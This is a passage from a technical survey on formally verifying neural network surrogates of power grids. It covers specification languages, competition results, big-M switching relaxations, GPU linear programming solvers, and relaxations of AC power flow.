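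Set-based verifiers pass a whole set of inputs through the network. NNV and nnenum use *star sets*, which describe each point as a centre plus a combination of directions, with linear inequalities on the coefficients. The starting set can include power balance as a constraint. For the reserve surrogate, every balanced point has the form (t, −t) with t between −1 and 1, so the set is a line segment. The input of neuron 2 is then zero along the whole segment, and the verifier has no multipliers to tune. CORA and PyRAT use *zonotopes*, which are simpler sets whose coefficients each vary independently between −1 and 1. A zonotope can represent this segment, but not a box with one corner cut off by a limit on the slack generator.

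Verifiers that use star sets or the simplex method are slower, because computing a bound over a star set generally requires solving a linear program, and the simplex method requires similar work for each case. Zhang and colleagues report that GCP-CROWN verified 23 of 30 properties, compared with 5 for Marabou and 2 for nnenum in results from the 2021 competition. On 72 properties of larger image classifiers, GCP-CROWN verified 63 and Marabou 39. These figures are old, and Marabou is not among the ranked tools of 2025 or 2026, so its current standing is hard to judge. In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases, NNV 1,991 and nnenum 1,378, although nnenum entered only about half of the benchmarks and ran without a GPU.

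A simplex-based verifier may still be the easiest choice for a small grid model with many equations. A mixed-integer solver is an alternative that accepts the same constraints and is more widely used in power systems.

### Stating the constraints in VNN-LIB 2.0

A verifier can use a constraint only if the user can express it in the tool's input format. Most tools read a network file and a separate specification written in the VNN-LIB language. The specification describes a counterexample, so the property holds if no input satisfies all of its conditions.

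*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists the weaknesses of version 1.0. That version assumed one network with one input and one output, and it had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. It is unclear whether version 1.0 allowed linear constraints. *VNN-LIB 2.0* describes the new version as having the same arithmetic as the old one, but the 2026 competition report lists linear arithmetic constraints among the things version 1.0 could not express. Without a formal grammar, users could not rely on different tools to interpret such a constraint in the same way.

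Version 2.0 settles this. Power balance between the surrogate's two inputs is a single line:

`(assert (== (+ X[0,0] X[0,1]) 0.0))`

The same form can relate inputs to outputs, or to hidden neurons that the user has named. Conditions can multiply variables together, and one specification can refer to several networks. Using several networks helps with grids because every variable has to belong to a declared network, so a phase angle cannot appear in an equation on its own. The user can declare a second, fixed network that converts angles into power injections, then require those injections to match the proxy's predictions minus the loads. This avoids adding layers to the trained proxy, so its file stays as deployed.

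An assertion always restricts the search. So if the proxy itself is supposed to balance generation and load, the specification has to assert the opposite, that the mismatch exceeds the tolerance in one direction or the other.

Tools can also declare which features they support, so a valid specification may still be one that a particular verifier refuses.

### Which tools coped in 2026

All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came in both versions of the language, and tools could fall back on version 1.0 when they met something they did not recognise. Four benchmarks in the extended track came only in version 2.0, so they are a better test of support. Each had 50 cases, and the table gives the number solved:

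| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | n2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control, nonlinear | 50 | 49 | 49 | – | 19 | 39 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, isomorphic networks | 50 | 38 | 40 | 32 | – | – |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, monotonicity | 50 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 50 | – |
| Network with several types of input | 50 | 50 | – | – | – | – |

The published results leave out tools that timed out on every case, so a dash does not prove that a tool lacked support. PyRAT's developers attribute its ability to handle the new properties to its zonotopes, which track relations between variables.

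Every answer on the last two benchmarks was a counterexample, so these results show that tools can read such specifications but not that they can prove that the specifications hold. On the first two, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and 46 properties respectively. The standard collision-avoidance networks have only 300 neurons and five inputs, far fewer inputs than a proxy for a large grid has.

In the main track, α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 points out of 2,400, as it had in 2025. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, was second with 2,279. PyRAT followed with 1,814, NeuralSAT with 1,726, NNV with 1,150 and CORA with 1,056. The benchmarks were mostly image classifiers and controllers, with each input limited to an interval. Only one benchmark, on AC-OPF, concerned power systems, and it treated power balance as a property to prove, so a tool's rank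 is weak evidence of how it would handle equalities that restrict the search.

### Equalities and rounding errors

Computers store most decimal numbers only approximately. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 differs from 0.3 by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so an exact power balance check fails if two generators produce 0.1 and 0.2 per unit for a load of 0.3. An inequality can absorb such errors if it has some slack, which an equality never has.

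Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it satisfied every condition to within a fixed tolerance. This changed the problem being solved. One tool could correctly prove the original property while another received credit for a point that broke it only after the organisers had loosened the constraints. The 2026 report describes stricter rules:

- The input must satisfy the original input conditions exactly.
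- The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the standard software, and the result must satisfy the output conditions exactly to count as a confirmed counterexample.
- If the outputs miss by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers cannot use the result to penalise another tool that claims a proof.

Under these rules, an equation between inputs must hold exactly. The phase-angle construction turns the equation into an output condition, where the 0.0001 tolerance applies. This tolerance equals 100 watts if the mismatch is in megawatts, but 10 kilowatts if it is in per unit on a base of 100 MW.

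An exact equality can also let any property pass, because a verifier that follows the computer's arithmetic exactly may find no representable input at which generation equals load. Most verifiers avoid this by reasoning about real numbers, but their proofs do not strictly cover the network as it runs. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users declare variables either in the network's own number format or as type `real`, which permits the verifier to ignore rounding. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU, but do not say this of its GPU mode.

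The practical remedy is to replace the equality with a narrow band, −ε ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ ε. The band contains every balanced point, so a proof over it also covers exact balance. For the reserve surrogate, the minimum falls from 0.75 to 0.75 − ε. With ε = 0.001, or 10 kilowatts in the surrogate's units, the margin shrinks by the same amount. The band should be much wider than the rounding errors and much narrower than the mismatch an operator can tolerate.

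Counterexamples are easy to check by running the network, but a claimed proof depends on the verifier's code and arithmetic. In the main track, the organisers recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and none from Vibecheck or PyRAT. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that another program can check.

### Constraint types and tools

The first three methods in the table are parts of α,β-CROWN. "Direct" means that the method's own formulation includes the constraint, though some released versions may lack a convenient way to enter it.

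| Constraint | GCP-CROWN | INVPROP | Clip-and-Verify | Marabou | Star sets (NNV, nnenum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear inequality between inputs | through an added first-layer neuron | through an added output | direct | direct | direct, in the starting set |
| Linear inequality between hidden neurons | direct | through an added output | converted to an input constraint | direct | direct |
| Inequality containing ReLU indicators | direct, with relaxed indicators | no | no | splits neurons instead | splits neurons instead |
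| Linear output condition that restricts the search | rewritten for the last hidden layer | direct | converted to an input constraint | direct | direct, on the final set |
| Linear equality | two inequalities | two inequalities | two inequalities | direct | two inequalities, or one variable fewer |
| Phase angles and other continuous auxiliary variables | as extra inputs | as extra inputs | as extra inputs | direct | as extra inputs |

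## Lines and generators that switch on or off

A phase angle can take any value within its limits, so a verifier can treat it as one more continuous input, but the status of a line or generator must be 0 or 1. Branch and bound starts by letting each status take any value from 0 to 1, and in a grid model this relaxation permits flows that no real grid could have.

### What a status of 0.9 allows

Problem 2 connects the status s of a line to its flow f with two big-M constraints:

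−M(1 − s) ≤ f − b(θᵢ − θⱼ) ≤ M(1 − s)

−M·s ≤ f ≤ M·s

When a line's status is 1, its flow f must satisfy the DC flow law, f = b(θᵢ − θⱼ). When the status is 0, the flow is zero and the voltage angles at the line's two ends can differ up to a limit set by the big-M constant, M.

With M = 10 and a line status of s = 0.9, the line can break the flow law by up to 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit while carrying up to 9 units. Limiting the number of outages doesn't prevent this. On a grid with four lines and at most one outage, the statuses must add up to at least 3, so all four can be 0.75. Every line can then break the flow law by up to 2.5 units at once, whereas a real outage exempts only the lost line.

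Pineda and Morales (2025), in *The Sweet Spot of Bound Tightening for Topology Optimization*, study a related problem in which the operator opens lines to reduce costs. They point out that fractional line statuses decouple the flows from the voltage angles, so power in the model can take any route, as if through a network of pipes.

In the three-bus ring, suppose the generator at bus 1 supplies a load of 45 MW at bus 3. Whichever line fails, no remaining line carries more than 45 MW, so the worst margin to the 50 MW limit is 5 MW. With M = 100 MW, the relaxation gives a bound of −13.3 MW on this margin. In the relaxed solution, all three statuses are 2/3 and the direct line carries 63.3 MW, of which 18.3 MW returns to bus 1 through bus 2. Power balances at every bus, but such a loop is impossible under the real flow laws.

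For this dispatch, the bound is 20 − M/3 MW, where 20 MW is the margin with every line in service. The relaxed flow laws allow a total error of up to M around the ring, and a third of that error falls on the direct line. With M = 1,000 MW, the bound falls to −313 MW. *A Bound Strengthening Method for Optimal Transmission Switching in Power Systems* (2017) states more generally that a sufficiently large M leaves the exact problem unchanged but can greatly enlarge its relaxation.

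When the direct line is out, the voltage angles at its two ends differ by 0.09 radians. M must therefore be at least 90 MW here, because a smaller value would exclude that outage from the search. Even the smallest valid M gives a bound of −10 MW.

No line can carry more than the 45 MW injected, so 45 can replace M in the second constraint, which raises the bound to the true 5 MW. This works in the ring because one line may have to carry the whole load, but on a large grid the total injection is far more than any single line carries. Pineda and Morales use each line's rating as the constant, which is correct for choosing a feasible topology. A verifier cannot use the ratings, because they would exclude the overloads it is meant to find.

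### Fixing the statuses one by one

Branch and bound removes the error by fixing one status at a time. With M = 100 MW for every constraint, the search in the ring goes as follows:

| Statuses fixed so far | Bound on the worst margin |
|---|---|
| none | −13.3 MW |
| line 1–3 out (so the others are in) | 5 MW |
| line 1–3 in | −13.3 MW |
| line 1–3 in, line 1–2 out | 5 MW |
| lines 1–3 and 1–2 in | −8.75 MW |
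| lines 1–3 and 1–2 in, line 2–3 out | 5 MW |
| all lines in | 20 MW |

The search proves the dispatch safe only after settling four cases (the intact grid and the three single outages). Listing these cases at the start would have taken less work.

Recomputing M after each split makes the search more efficient. Once the direct line is in service, it carries at most 45 MW, so θ₁ is at most 0.045 radians. M for the other two lines can then be reduced to 45 MW, which raises the bound for this case from −13.3 to 5 MW, and a single split completes the proof. *Learning-Assisted Optimization for Transmission Switching* (2023) uses the same effect on larger grids, fixing some line statuses to allow smaller values of M for the remaining lines. Because it fixes those statuses by prediction, it loses the guarantee of optimality that branch and bound keeps by examining both cases.

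Finding a small valid M is difficult when any line may switch. Pineda and Morales tested this on a 118-bus grid with 186 switchable lines and 300 load patterns. For each line, they solved small optimisation problems to find the largest possible angle difference across it. When they let all the other statuses take any value between 0 and 1, M did not shrink. When they required the statuses of nearby lines, about 20 on average, to be exactly 0 or 1, M shrank by 3.4% and the limits on flows tightened by 14%. The average total time fell from 327 to 181 seconds, and the number of cases unsolved after an hour fell from 20 to 9. Applying this requirement to about 86 nearby lines tightened the limits further, but the extra computation raised the total time to 521 seconds.

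They also tried Gurobi's indicator constraints, which describe the on and off cases without an M. With no limits on the angle differences, solving took 1,026 seconds on average and left 60 cases unsolved. The reported cost differed by up to 17% from the cost they obtained by solving the dispatch again with the same lines open. Adding the limits back reduced the average time to 252 seconds, so the limits still need to be calculated when using indicator constraints.

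### Generators with a minimum output

In unit commitment, a generator's status z determines its range of output:

z·Pmin ≤ p ≤ z·Pmax

When z = 0.5, the generator may run at half its minimum, which no real unit can do.

In the ring with a load of 90 MW, a 40 MW minimum on the expensive generator raised the hourly cost from $2,700 to $3,000, because the generator had to produce more than the 30 MW that the line limit required. If its maximum is 90 MW, the relaxed problem allows it to produce 30 MW with any z between 1/3 and 3/4, so the optimal cost falls back to $2,700. If the generator also has a start-up cost, the relaxed cost can include just a third of it. Fixing z at 0 or 1 restores the correct answer, because z = 0 leaves the line overloaded and z = 1 gives $3,000.

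Relaxed statuses cause another problem when a neural surrogate takes them as inputs, as a surrogate for grid stability may. The solver can then evaluate the neural network with a generator one-third on. Training data contains no such operating point, so the neural network's output there has no physical meaning, but that output can still determine the bound.

### Why splitting neurons doesn't split statuses

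*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a ReLU split as fixing the sign of one neuron's input. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) introduced splits at points other than zero for functions that are not piecewise linear.

None of this fixes a line as on or off. In the ring example, the dispatch is constant, so there are no neurons left to split, and the bound is still −13.3 MW. In a larger problem, a verifier could split every neuron in the neural network and still have the same error in every case. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) lets a verifier fix 0/1 variables during its search, but these are ReLU indicators, each of which belongs to a neuron.

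Treating the status as an extra network input doesn't solve the problem either, because splitting the input box, as Li, Zhong and colleagues describe, gives the status ranges 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1. The search should cover only the points 0 and 1, but further halving leaves many boxes that contain only fractional values.

A verifier that uses output constraints when computing bounds could get around this with one extra neuron per status. The smaller of s and 1 − s is zero only when s is 0 or 1, and the identity for a minimum turns this into the constraint

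s − ReLU(2s − 1) = 0

If the verifier splits this neuron, the off case requires s = 0 and the on case requires s = 1, so an ordinary ReLU split also splits the status. The verifier must still include the big-M constraints as output constraints, and the angles still need valid limits. No published work appears to have tested this construction on a grid.

Statuses are easier to handle when the neural network predicts them. For example, if a line is switched on when the neural network's output for it is positive, the verifier can split on the sign of that output, as it does for a ReLU's input. Each case then fixes the line's status.

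### Listing the cases, branching or using a mixed-integer solver

For N-1 security, checking each outage separately is usually best. A grid with m lines has m + 1 cases, including the one with no outage, and rank-one updates give the flows for each without big-M constraints. A GPU can process the cases in batches. In the worst case, branching on the line statuses reaches the same m + 1 cases. It saves work only if one bound settles many outages at once, which is unlikely near the top of the search because the relaxation is weak.

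Listing every combination of statuses becomes impractical when many components can switch independently. Forty generators have about 10¹² combinations in a single hour, and a day's schedule sets their statuses for 24 hours. The search must then reach conclusions about large groups of combinations without examining each one.

Branching inside a verifier could do this, and Chevalier and colleagues designed their multiplier formula with branching in mind. The formula can compute a bound for any case in the search, with each status either fixed or relaxed. Their 4-bus test stopped at the first relaxation, before any branching. A full implementation would also need rules for choosing which status or neuron to split next and for updating M and the angle limits after each split.

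A mixed-integer solver can already handle switchable lines, switchable generators and neurons in the same problem. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the verifier α,β-CROWN also passes smaller networks to a mixed-integer program, with neuron ranges from its own bound propagation. For a modest network attached to a grid with many switches, adding the grid constraints to that program is probably simpler than adding splits on line and generator status to the verifier. The difficulty is speed, since conventional solvers process the linear relaxations on a CPU.

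### Solving the relaxations on a GPU

Newer linear programming solvers run on GPUs and could compete with extended verifiers. They accept constraints of the form l ≤ Ax ≤ u, and setting l = u gives an equality. The power balance, big-M and relaxed neuron constraints can therefore all be written as rows of A.

Most of these solvers use the *primal-dual hybrid gradient* method. It keeps a value for every variable and a multiplier for every constraint. Each iteration does the following:

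1. Move the variables in the direction that lowers the objective, including the multiplier terms, and clip them to their limits.
2. Adjust each multiplier according to how far the new values violate its constraint.

Most of the computation is multiplying by the matrix A and its transpose, which suits a GPU. Chevalier and colleagues' formula instead adjusts only the multipliers and gives the best values of the variables in closed form.

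*Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (Blin, Gualandi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to solve many related linear programs at once. The programs share the constraint matrix A and differ only in their objectives or variable limits, as in a search over which lines are on or off. In one test, multiplying A by a matrix with 512 columns took about 0.03 milliseconds, no longer than multiplying it by one with 32.

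They used this method to tighten variable ranges in a set of neural network verification problems. It was 25.7 times faster on average than Gurobi solving the same programs one after another. They note that 26 CPU cores working perfectly in parallel would match this speed. The method can also help choose which status to split, by trying both values of every undecided status and comparing the bounds. For this task, the GPU was 12 to 489 times faster than eight CPU threads on four families of general optimisation problems. But a CPU method with a cap on its steps was faster on most kinds of problem in a standard library.

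An approximate solution can give a lower bound that is slightly too high, which could lead a verifier to accept an unsafe network. Blin and colleagues therefore set a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ on the multipliers' conditions and subtract a safety allowance from each lower bound. If every variable has finite limits, putting any permitted multipliers into the closed form for a box also gives a valid bound, apart from rounding errors.

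Some combinations of statuses have no solution, for example because a generator cannot reach the load. *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) presents a GPU solver that can also return a certificate of infeasibility, which would let a search discard such a combination. The certificate would also help a user find constraints that contradict each other by mistake.

### Results on unit commitment

*Evaluating a GPU-Enabled Solver for Scalable Unit Commitment in Large Power Grids* (Sharadga, Chehade and Mohammadi, 2026) tested this approach on grids with 4,224 to 6,717 buses. The largest problems had more than five million variables. A GPU solved the first linear relaxation, and Gurobi did the rest, including the branching, on a CPU. Across 57 scenarios, the objective values were almost identical to those from the CPU version.

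The time savings were moderate. On the 6,049-bus grid with a 48-hour schedule, the average time fell from 29.4 minutes with the CPU version to 10.2 with the GPU version. Part of that difference arose because the CPU algorithms waited for each other after one had finished. Once the researchers corrected this, the CPU average was 19.7 minutes, so the GPU version was 1.9 times faster. On the 4,224-bus grid with an 8-hour schedule, the GPU version was slower than the CPU version.

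The two versions also failed on partly different cases. In a second set of 59 scenarios, the CPU version left five unsolved after two hours and the GPU version left four, but only two scenarios were unsolved by both. Running both at the same time and stopping when either finished was up to 3.2 times faster on average than the CPU version alone.

In the largest test, on a 23,643-bus grid, speeding up only the first relaxation had a limited effect. The GPU reduced the time for that relaxation and the clean-up step after it from 78 to 62 minutes. The total fell only from 177 to 162 minutes, because most of the remaining time went into branching on the CPU.

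Guan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *B3-PWL*, move the relaxations inside the search to the GPU as well. A CPU keeps track of the open cases and sends them to the GPU in batches. They tested the method on problems with piecewise linear costs, including the commitment of 40 generators. These are the times to find a schedule and prove it within 1% of the optimum:

| Periods | B3-PWL | Gurobi | HiGHS | SCIP |
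|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 s | 4.02 s | 0.06 s | 0.12 s |
| 6 | 2.12 s | 0.61 s | 11.0 s | 21.1 s |
| 12 | 2.92 s | 1.19 s | 14.2 s | 36.4 s |
| 24 | 5.93 s | 3.04 s | 39.9 s | over 300 s |

B3-PWL was much faster than the open-source CPU solvers HiGHS and SCIP on the longer schedules, but Gurobi was about twice as fast as B3-PWL overall.

Its main weakness is that it raises the lower bound slowly, and a safety proof depends entirely on that bound. Guan and colleagues found that it usually reaches a good solution early and then spends most of its time raising the bound. On a separate set of 43 problems, tightening the required gap from 1% to 0.1% raised the number that ran out of time from 3 to 12. But verification needs only a lower bound above zero, so the solver could stop well before the gap closes if the true margin is comfortable.

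A GPU linear programming solver handles the grid's constraints directly but is slower than the bound propagation in α,β-CROWN. It therefore looks most promising for a small neural network attached to a large grid model, while bound propagation has the advantage for a large neural network with few grid constraints. None of these GPU studies tested a neural network together with a grid's switching constraints.

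### A neural network that decides which lines to shut off

The 2025 load-shedding study by Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues uses a neural network to choose which lines to shut off to reduce wildfire risk. Solving this optimisation problem for a 118-bus grid takes more than 15 hours, even with a convex relaxation of the AC equations. The neural network takes the loads, each line's fire risk and the weight given to fire risk, and predicts the probability that each line should stay on.

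The researchers wrote the search for the most damaging inputs as an attacker-defender problem:

maximise over the network's inputs (minimise over the operator's responses the load disconnected)

The attacker can vary each load by up to 25% above or below nominal, and can set the fire risks and their weight between 0.25 and 0.75. The neural network then determines which lines are on or off, and the defender adjusts the generators to supply as much load as possible.

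The convex relaxation of the AC equations gives the defender every option the real grid allows, plus some it doesn't. Replacing the inner minimisation with a maximisation over multipliers makes both levels maximisations, so they merge into a single problem. Any inputs and permitted multipliers then give a lower bound on the true worst case for the on/off statuses in the model.

Those statuses are the neural network's probabilities, so a line can have a status of 0.7. In operation, a line stays on if its probability is at least 0.5 and shuts off otherwise. This rounding has no useful gradient for the solver to follow, so the researchers searched with the probabilities, rounded the statuses afterwards, and solved the defender's problem again.

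They compared the results with the worst of 100 random inputs for each network. They give no unit for the disconnected load, but the ratios are informative:

| Grid | Units per hidden layer | Search, before rounding | Random, before rounding | Search, after rounding | Random, after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 32 | 2.28 | 0.65 | 2.89 | 1.99 |
| 14 buses | 2,048 | 2.19 | 2.05 | 2.35 | 2.05 |
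| 24 buses | 32 | 18.05 | 1.49 | 20.79 | 5.78 |
| 24 buses | 2,048 | 18.97 | 3.90 | 18.97 | 7.30 |
| 118 buses | 32 | 10.45 | 4.68 | 28.18 | 23.07 |
| 118 buses | 2,048 | 35.68 | 17.61 | 38.68 | 27.22 |

The figures after rounding were calculated with the full AC equations. The searches took about 1 to 31 seconds. The search also did better than random sampling for the two intermediate network sizes tested on each grid.

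On the 118-bus grid, rounding raised the disconnected load for the smallest network from 10.45 to 28.18, and the search's advantage over random sampling fell from 123% to 22%. The search could not account for this increase, so other inputs that scored low before rounding could be even worse after it.

The random comparison is also fairly weak. One hundred samples cover little of a space with so many loads. On the 118-bus grid, the comparison excluded samples for which the solver could not find a feasible response, often because the network had shut off many lines. Some of those samples could have been among the most severe.

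To get a guarantee for the network as deployed, the researchers then fixed the rounded statuses and solved the convex relaxation of the defender's problem. Apart from numerical error, its minimum is a lower bound on the load the operator would have to disconnect for those inputs. The full AC calculation used a local solver, so it could have missed a better response, but its results were within about 3% of the guaranteed ones.

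The study therefore finds a guaranteed bad case but does not certify a maximum. An upper bound would have to cover every input, and the researchers propose relaxing the neural network to get one. The study also relaxes the power flow equations, which gives the defender too much freedom and so understates the load lost. An upper bound would instead have to rest on responses that the real grid could carry out.

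## Nonlinear AC power flow constraints

The load-shedding study relaxed the AC power flow equations because they contain products of voltages and sines of angles. Mixed-integer linear programs and the multiplier formula need linear constraints, so they cannot represent these equations exactly. A verifier must bound each nonlinear term with simpler expressions, and whether a proof succeeds often depends on how tight those bounds are.

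### One product and its linear bounds

On a line without losses, the active power flow is b·vᵢ·vⱼ·sin(θᵢ − θⱼ). Splitting each voltage into a real part, v·cos θ, and an imaginary part, v·sin θ, removes the sine and leaves only products. Giraud and colleagues use this rectangular form for that reason. In the three-bus ring, with bus 3 as the reference, the flow on the direct line becomes

1,000·x·y

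where x is the imaginary part of the voltage at bus 1 and y is the real part at bus 3.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 0.1, and y between 0.95 and 1.05. Then x and y − 0.95 are both at least zero, so their product is too, which gives xy ≥ 0.95x. Multiplying the other pairs of limits in the same way gives four linear bounds in all, here in MW:

- flow ≥ 950x
- flow ≥ 1,050x + 100y − 105
- flow ≤ 1,050x
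- flow ≤ 950x + 100y − 95

These bounds form the *McCormick relaxation*. At x = 0.05 and y = 1, the line carries 50 MW, but the bounds allow anything from 47.5 to 52.5 MW. A verifier could therefore report an overload on a line that is just within its limit.

The largest error is 1,000 times the product of the widths of the x and y ranges, divided by four, which is 2.5 MW here. If both ranges were ten times wider, it would be 250 MW. Loose bounds on a neural network's predicted voltages therefore cause much larger errors in an AC problem than in a linear one.

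Multipliers alone don't solve this. With p as the flow, adding λ(p − 1,000xy) to the objective still gives a valid bound for every λ, but the objective now contains a product. In a large grid, many such products share variables, and minimising their sum over a box has no closed form. A verifier can instead attach the multipliers to the linear bounds, but even the best multipliers then give only the minimum of the relaxed problem. Fixing every neuron and line status no longer closes the gap, because the remaining problem is non-convex.

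A MILP solver can include the four inequalities, but it then solves the relaxation exactly, not the original problem. Keeping the products turns the MILP into a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, which is much harder to solve. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis report that when Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis tried to find the worst line overload of an AC-OPF proxy on a 39-bus grid, the solver had not closed the optimality gap after five hours. For DC-OPF, Venzke and colleagues' programs for generator and line violations took minutes on average to solve on grids of up to 300 buses.

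### Splitting products and sines

Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero removes its relaxation error, but no single split does this for products or sines. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis noted that verifiers at the time usually could not resolve problems with quadratic terms if the initial bounds were inconclusive.

GenBaB, the branching method in α,β-CROWN, can split the input range of any nonlinear function. According to Giraud and colleagues, it searches for the split point, not necessarily zero, that gives the tightest bounds on the two sides.

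In the ring, splitting x at 0.05 halves its range, so the largest error falls from 2.5 to 1.25 MW. The bounds are also exact at the split point, where they had allowed up to 52.5 MW. Five rounds of halving bring the largest error below 0.1 MW. This takes little computation for one product, but a bus with many lines has many products.

Splitting affects the sines differently. If the angle difference across a line of the ring can range from −0.5 to 0.5 radians, and both voltages are 1, the best straight-line bounds on the sine differ from the true flow by up to about 10 MW. Splitting the range at zero separates the part of the curve that bends upwards from the part that bends downwards, and reduces the error to about 8 MW. Splitting each half again reduces it to about 3 MW. For angle differences within 0.1 radians, the error is below 0.1 MW without splitting, so the products are usually the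 greater difficulty.

These splits shrink the error but never remove it. Given enough time, a verifier can decide a property that holds with a positive margin, but it may never decide one whose true margin is exactly zero. This problem does not arise for a ReLU network with linear constraints, because the verifier has only a finite number of cases to check.

### A semidefinite relaxation for power flow surrogates

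Kody and colleagues left open how wrong their power flow surrogate could be. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis developed a way to bound this error. Their surrogates have the same form, a linear approximation plus one layer of ReLUs. The inputs are the real and imaginary parts of every bus voltage, and the outputs are squared voltage magnitudes, power injections and squared line currents. Each true value is a quadratic function of the voltages, xᵀMx, so the worst underestimate of output i is

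maximum of xᵀMᵢx − NNᵢ(x), over all voltages x whose predicted outputs are within the grid's limits

The limits apply to the predictions because a solver using the surrogate would have only those values. With a 0/1 variable for each neuron, the problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program.

The relaxation replaces each product xⱼxₖ with a new variable Xⱼₖ, which makes the objective linear. The matrix X should equal xxᵀ, but that condition is non-convex, so the relaxation requires only that X − xxᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. This condition is convex, and the result is a *semidefinite program*. The relaxation handles the neurons' 0/1 variables in the same way, since a number is 0 or 1 exactly when it equals its own square.

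For a single voltage component v, the condition reduces to X ≥ v². Nothing limits X from above, so the bound on the error can be infinite. Multiplying pairs of linear constraints gives an upper limit. If v lies between −1.1 and 1.1, then (1.1 − v)(1.1 + v) ≥ 0, which means X ≤ 1.21. If v lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the same step gives X ≤ 2v − 0.99. At v = 1, X is then at most 1.01, close to the true value of 1. These inequalities are called *Sherali–Adams cuts*, and the four McCormick bounds are cuts of this kind.

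The number of possible cuts is the square of the number of constraints. One problem on a 14-bus grid has 398 linear constraints and therefore 158,404 possible cuts, far too many to include. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis solve the problem with a few cuts, add the cuts that the solution violates most, and solve again. In one example, adding eight cuts in each of four rounds made about 2,500 other cuts hold. Every round gives a valid bound at least as tight as the previous one.

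They tested the method with every load free to vary by up to 50% either side of its nominal value. On each grid, they used ten rounds of cuts to bound the errors in active and reactive power injection at the five buses with the most connections. They then gave Gurobi the same time to solve the original quadratic program. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the semidefinite bound was tighter than Gurobi's.

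| Buses | ReLUs | Injection | Gurobi's bound ÷ semidefinite bound, mean | Range | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 25 | active | 10.1 | 0.98–24.0 | 12 s |
| | | reactive | 8.5 | 1.5–13.2 | 12 s |
| 57 | 50 | active | 3.7 | 0.29–8.0 | 274 s |
| | | reactive | 2.1 | 0.37–6.5 | 325 s |
| 118 | 75 | active | 2.2 | 0.48–5.9 | 773 s |
| | | reactive | 0.91 | 0.4–1.8 | 836 s |
| 200 | 100 | active | 948.6 | 5.4–1,880 | 2,297 s |
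| | | reactive | 273.0 | 1.8–617 | 2,560 s |

The semidefinite bound was usually tighter, but its advantage was smaller at 118 buses than at 14, and for reactive power at 118 buses Gurobi's bound was slightly tighter on average. The huge ratios at 200 buses probably arose because Gurobi made so little progress in about 40 minutes. Gurobi also has a clear advantage when the quadratic part of the problem is convex. For one squared voltage on the 57-bus grid, it found the exact answer almost 100 times faster than the semidefinite method, which came within 5% of it.

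Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis report these ratios without judging the size of the bounds, so the results compare two methods but don't establish whether any surrogate is accurate enough to use. Each output also needs two runs, one for errors in each direction. The 200-bus surrogate has 1,090 outputs, so checking all of them at the speed in the table would take about two months on one machine, although most outputs should be easier to check than the ones tested.

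Numerical accuracy was the greatest difficulty. The networks' weights span several orders of magnitude, and multiplying constraints together widens that span. The solver failed to converge properly in several tests, even after Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis loosened its tolerances to 10⁻⁶. The largest matrix had 599 rows, and they expect much larger ones to be impractical.

### The ml4acopf benchmark

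Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory instead built the AC equations into the network in ml4acopf, the competition's AC-OPF benchmark. The layers that follow the ReLU proxy calculate the violation of each constraint using squares, sines, cosines and sigmoids. The researchers chose this form because the specification language could not express trigonometric functions. The verifier needs only a range of loads and a threshold for the violation.

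Each test concerns one of four properties:

- power balance at the buses
- the thermal limits of lines
- the active and reactive power limits of generators
- the voltage limits at buses

The benchmark has nine networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs. Each load has an active and a reactive input, so this corresponds to 11 to 201 loads. There are 69 cases, with an average time limit of ten minutes. The table gives the number of cases that each tool proved or refuted. The 2025 results are from Kaulen and colleagues, and the 2026 results are from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A dash means that the tool has no published result.

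| Tool | 2025: proved | 2025: refuted | 2026: proved | 2026: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 58 | 5 | 62 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 60 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | – | – | 45 | 3 |
| PyRAT | 36 | 3 | 34 | 6 |
| NNV | 17 | 0 | 16 | 3 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 17 | 0 |
| n2v | – | – | 13 | 3 |
| SobolBox | 54 (not true proofs) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In 2026, α,β-CROWN left only one case unsolved. It proved 62 cases, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses the same kind of linear bounds with tuned slopes but no branching, proved 17. Most of α,β-CROWN's proofs therefore probably depended on branching or on tighter bounds for the nonlinear functions.

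SobolBox's 54 "proofs" in 2025 are verdicts that its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. The tool samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports a property as safe if it finds no violation. Tools that do prove the property confirm that most cases are safe, but a grid operator could not rely on SobolBox's answer alone.

The near-perfect score shows that a verifier can handle AC equations for networks with hundreds of inputs, but not that AC-OPF verification is solved. The designers centred each load range on a single load profile with a known feasible solution, and tuned the cases to withstand a simple attack. Verifying these cases is easier than certifying a network over its whole operating range against limits that matter to an operator. Even so, α,β-CROWN found violations in six of the cases that the simple attack had missed.

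### Training against certified violations

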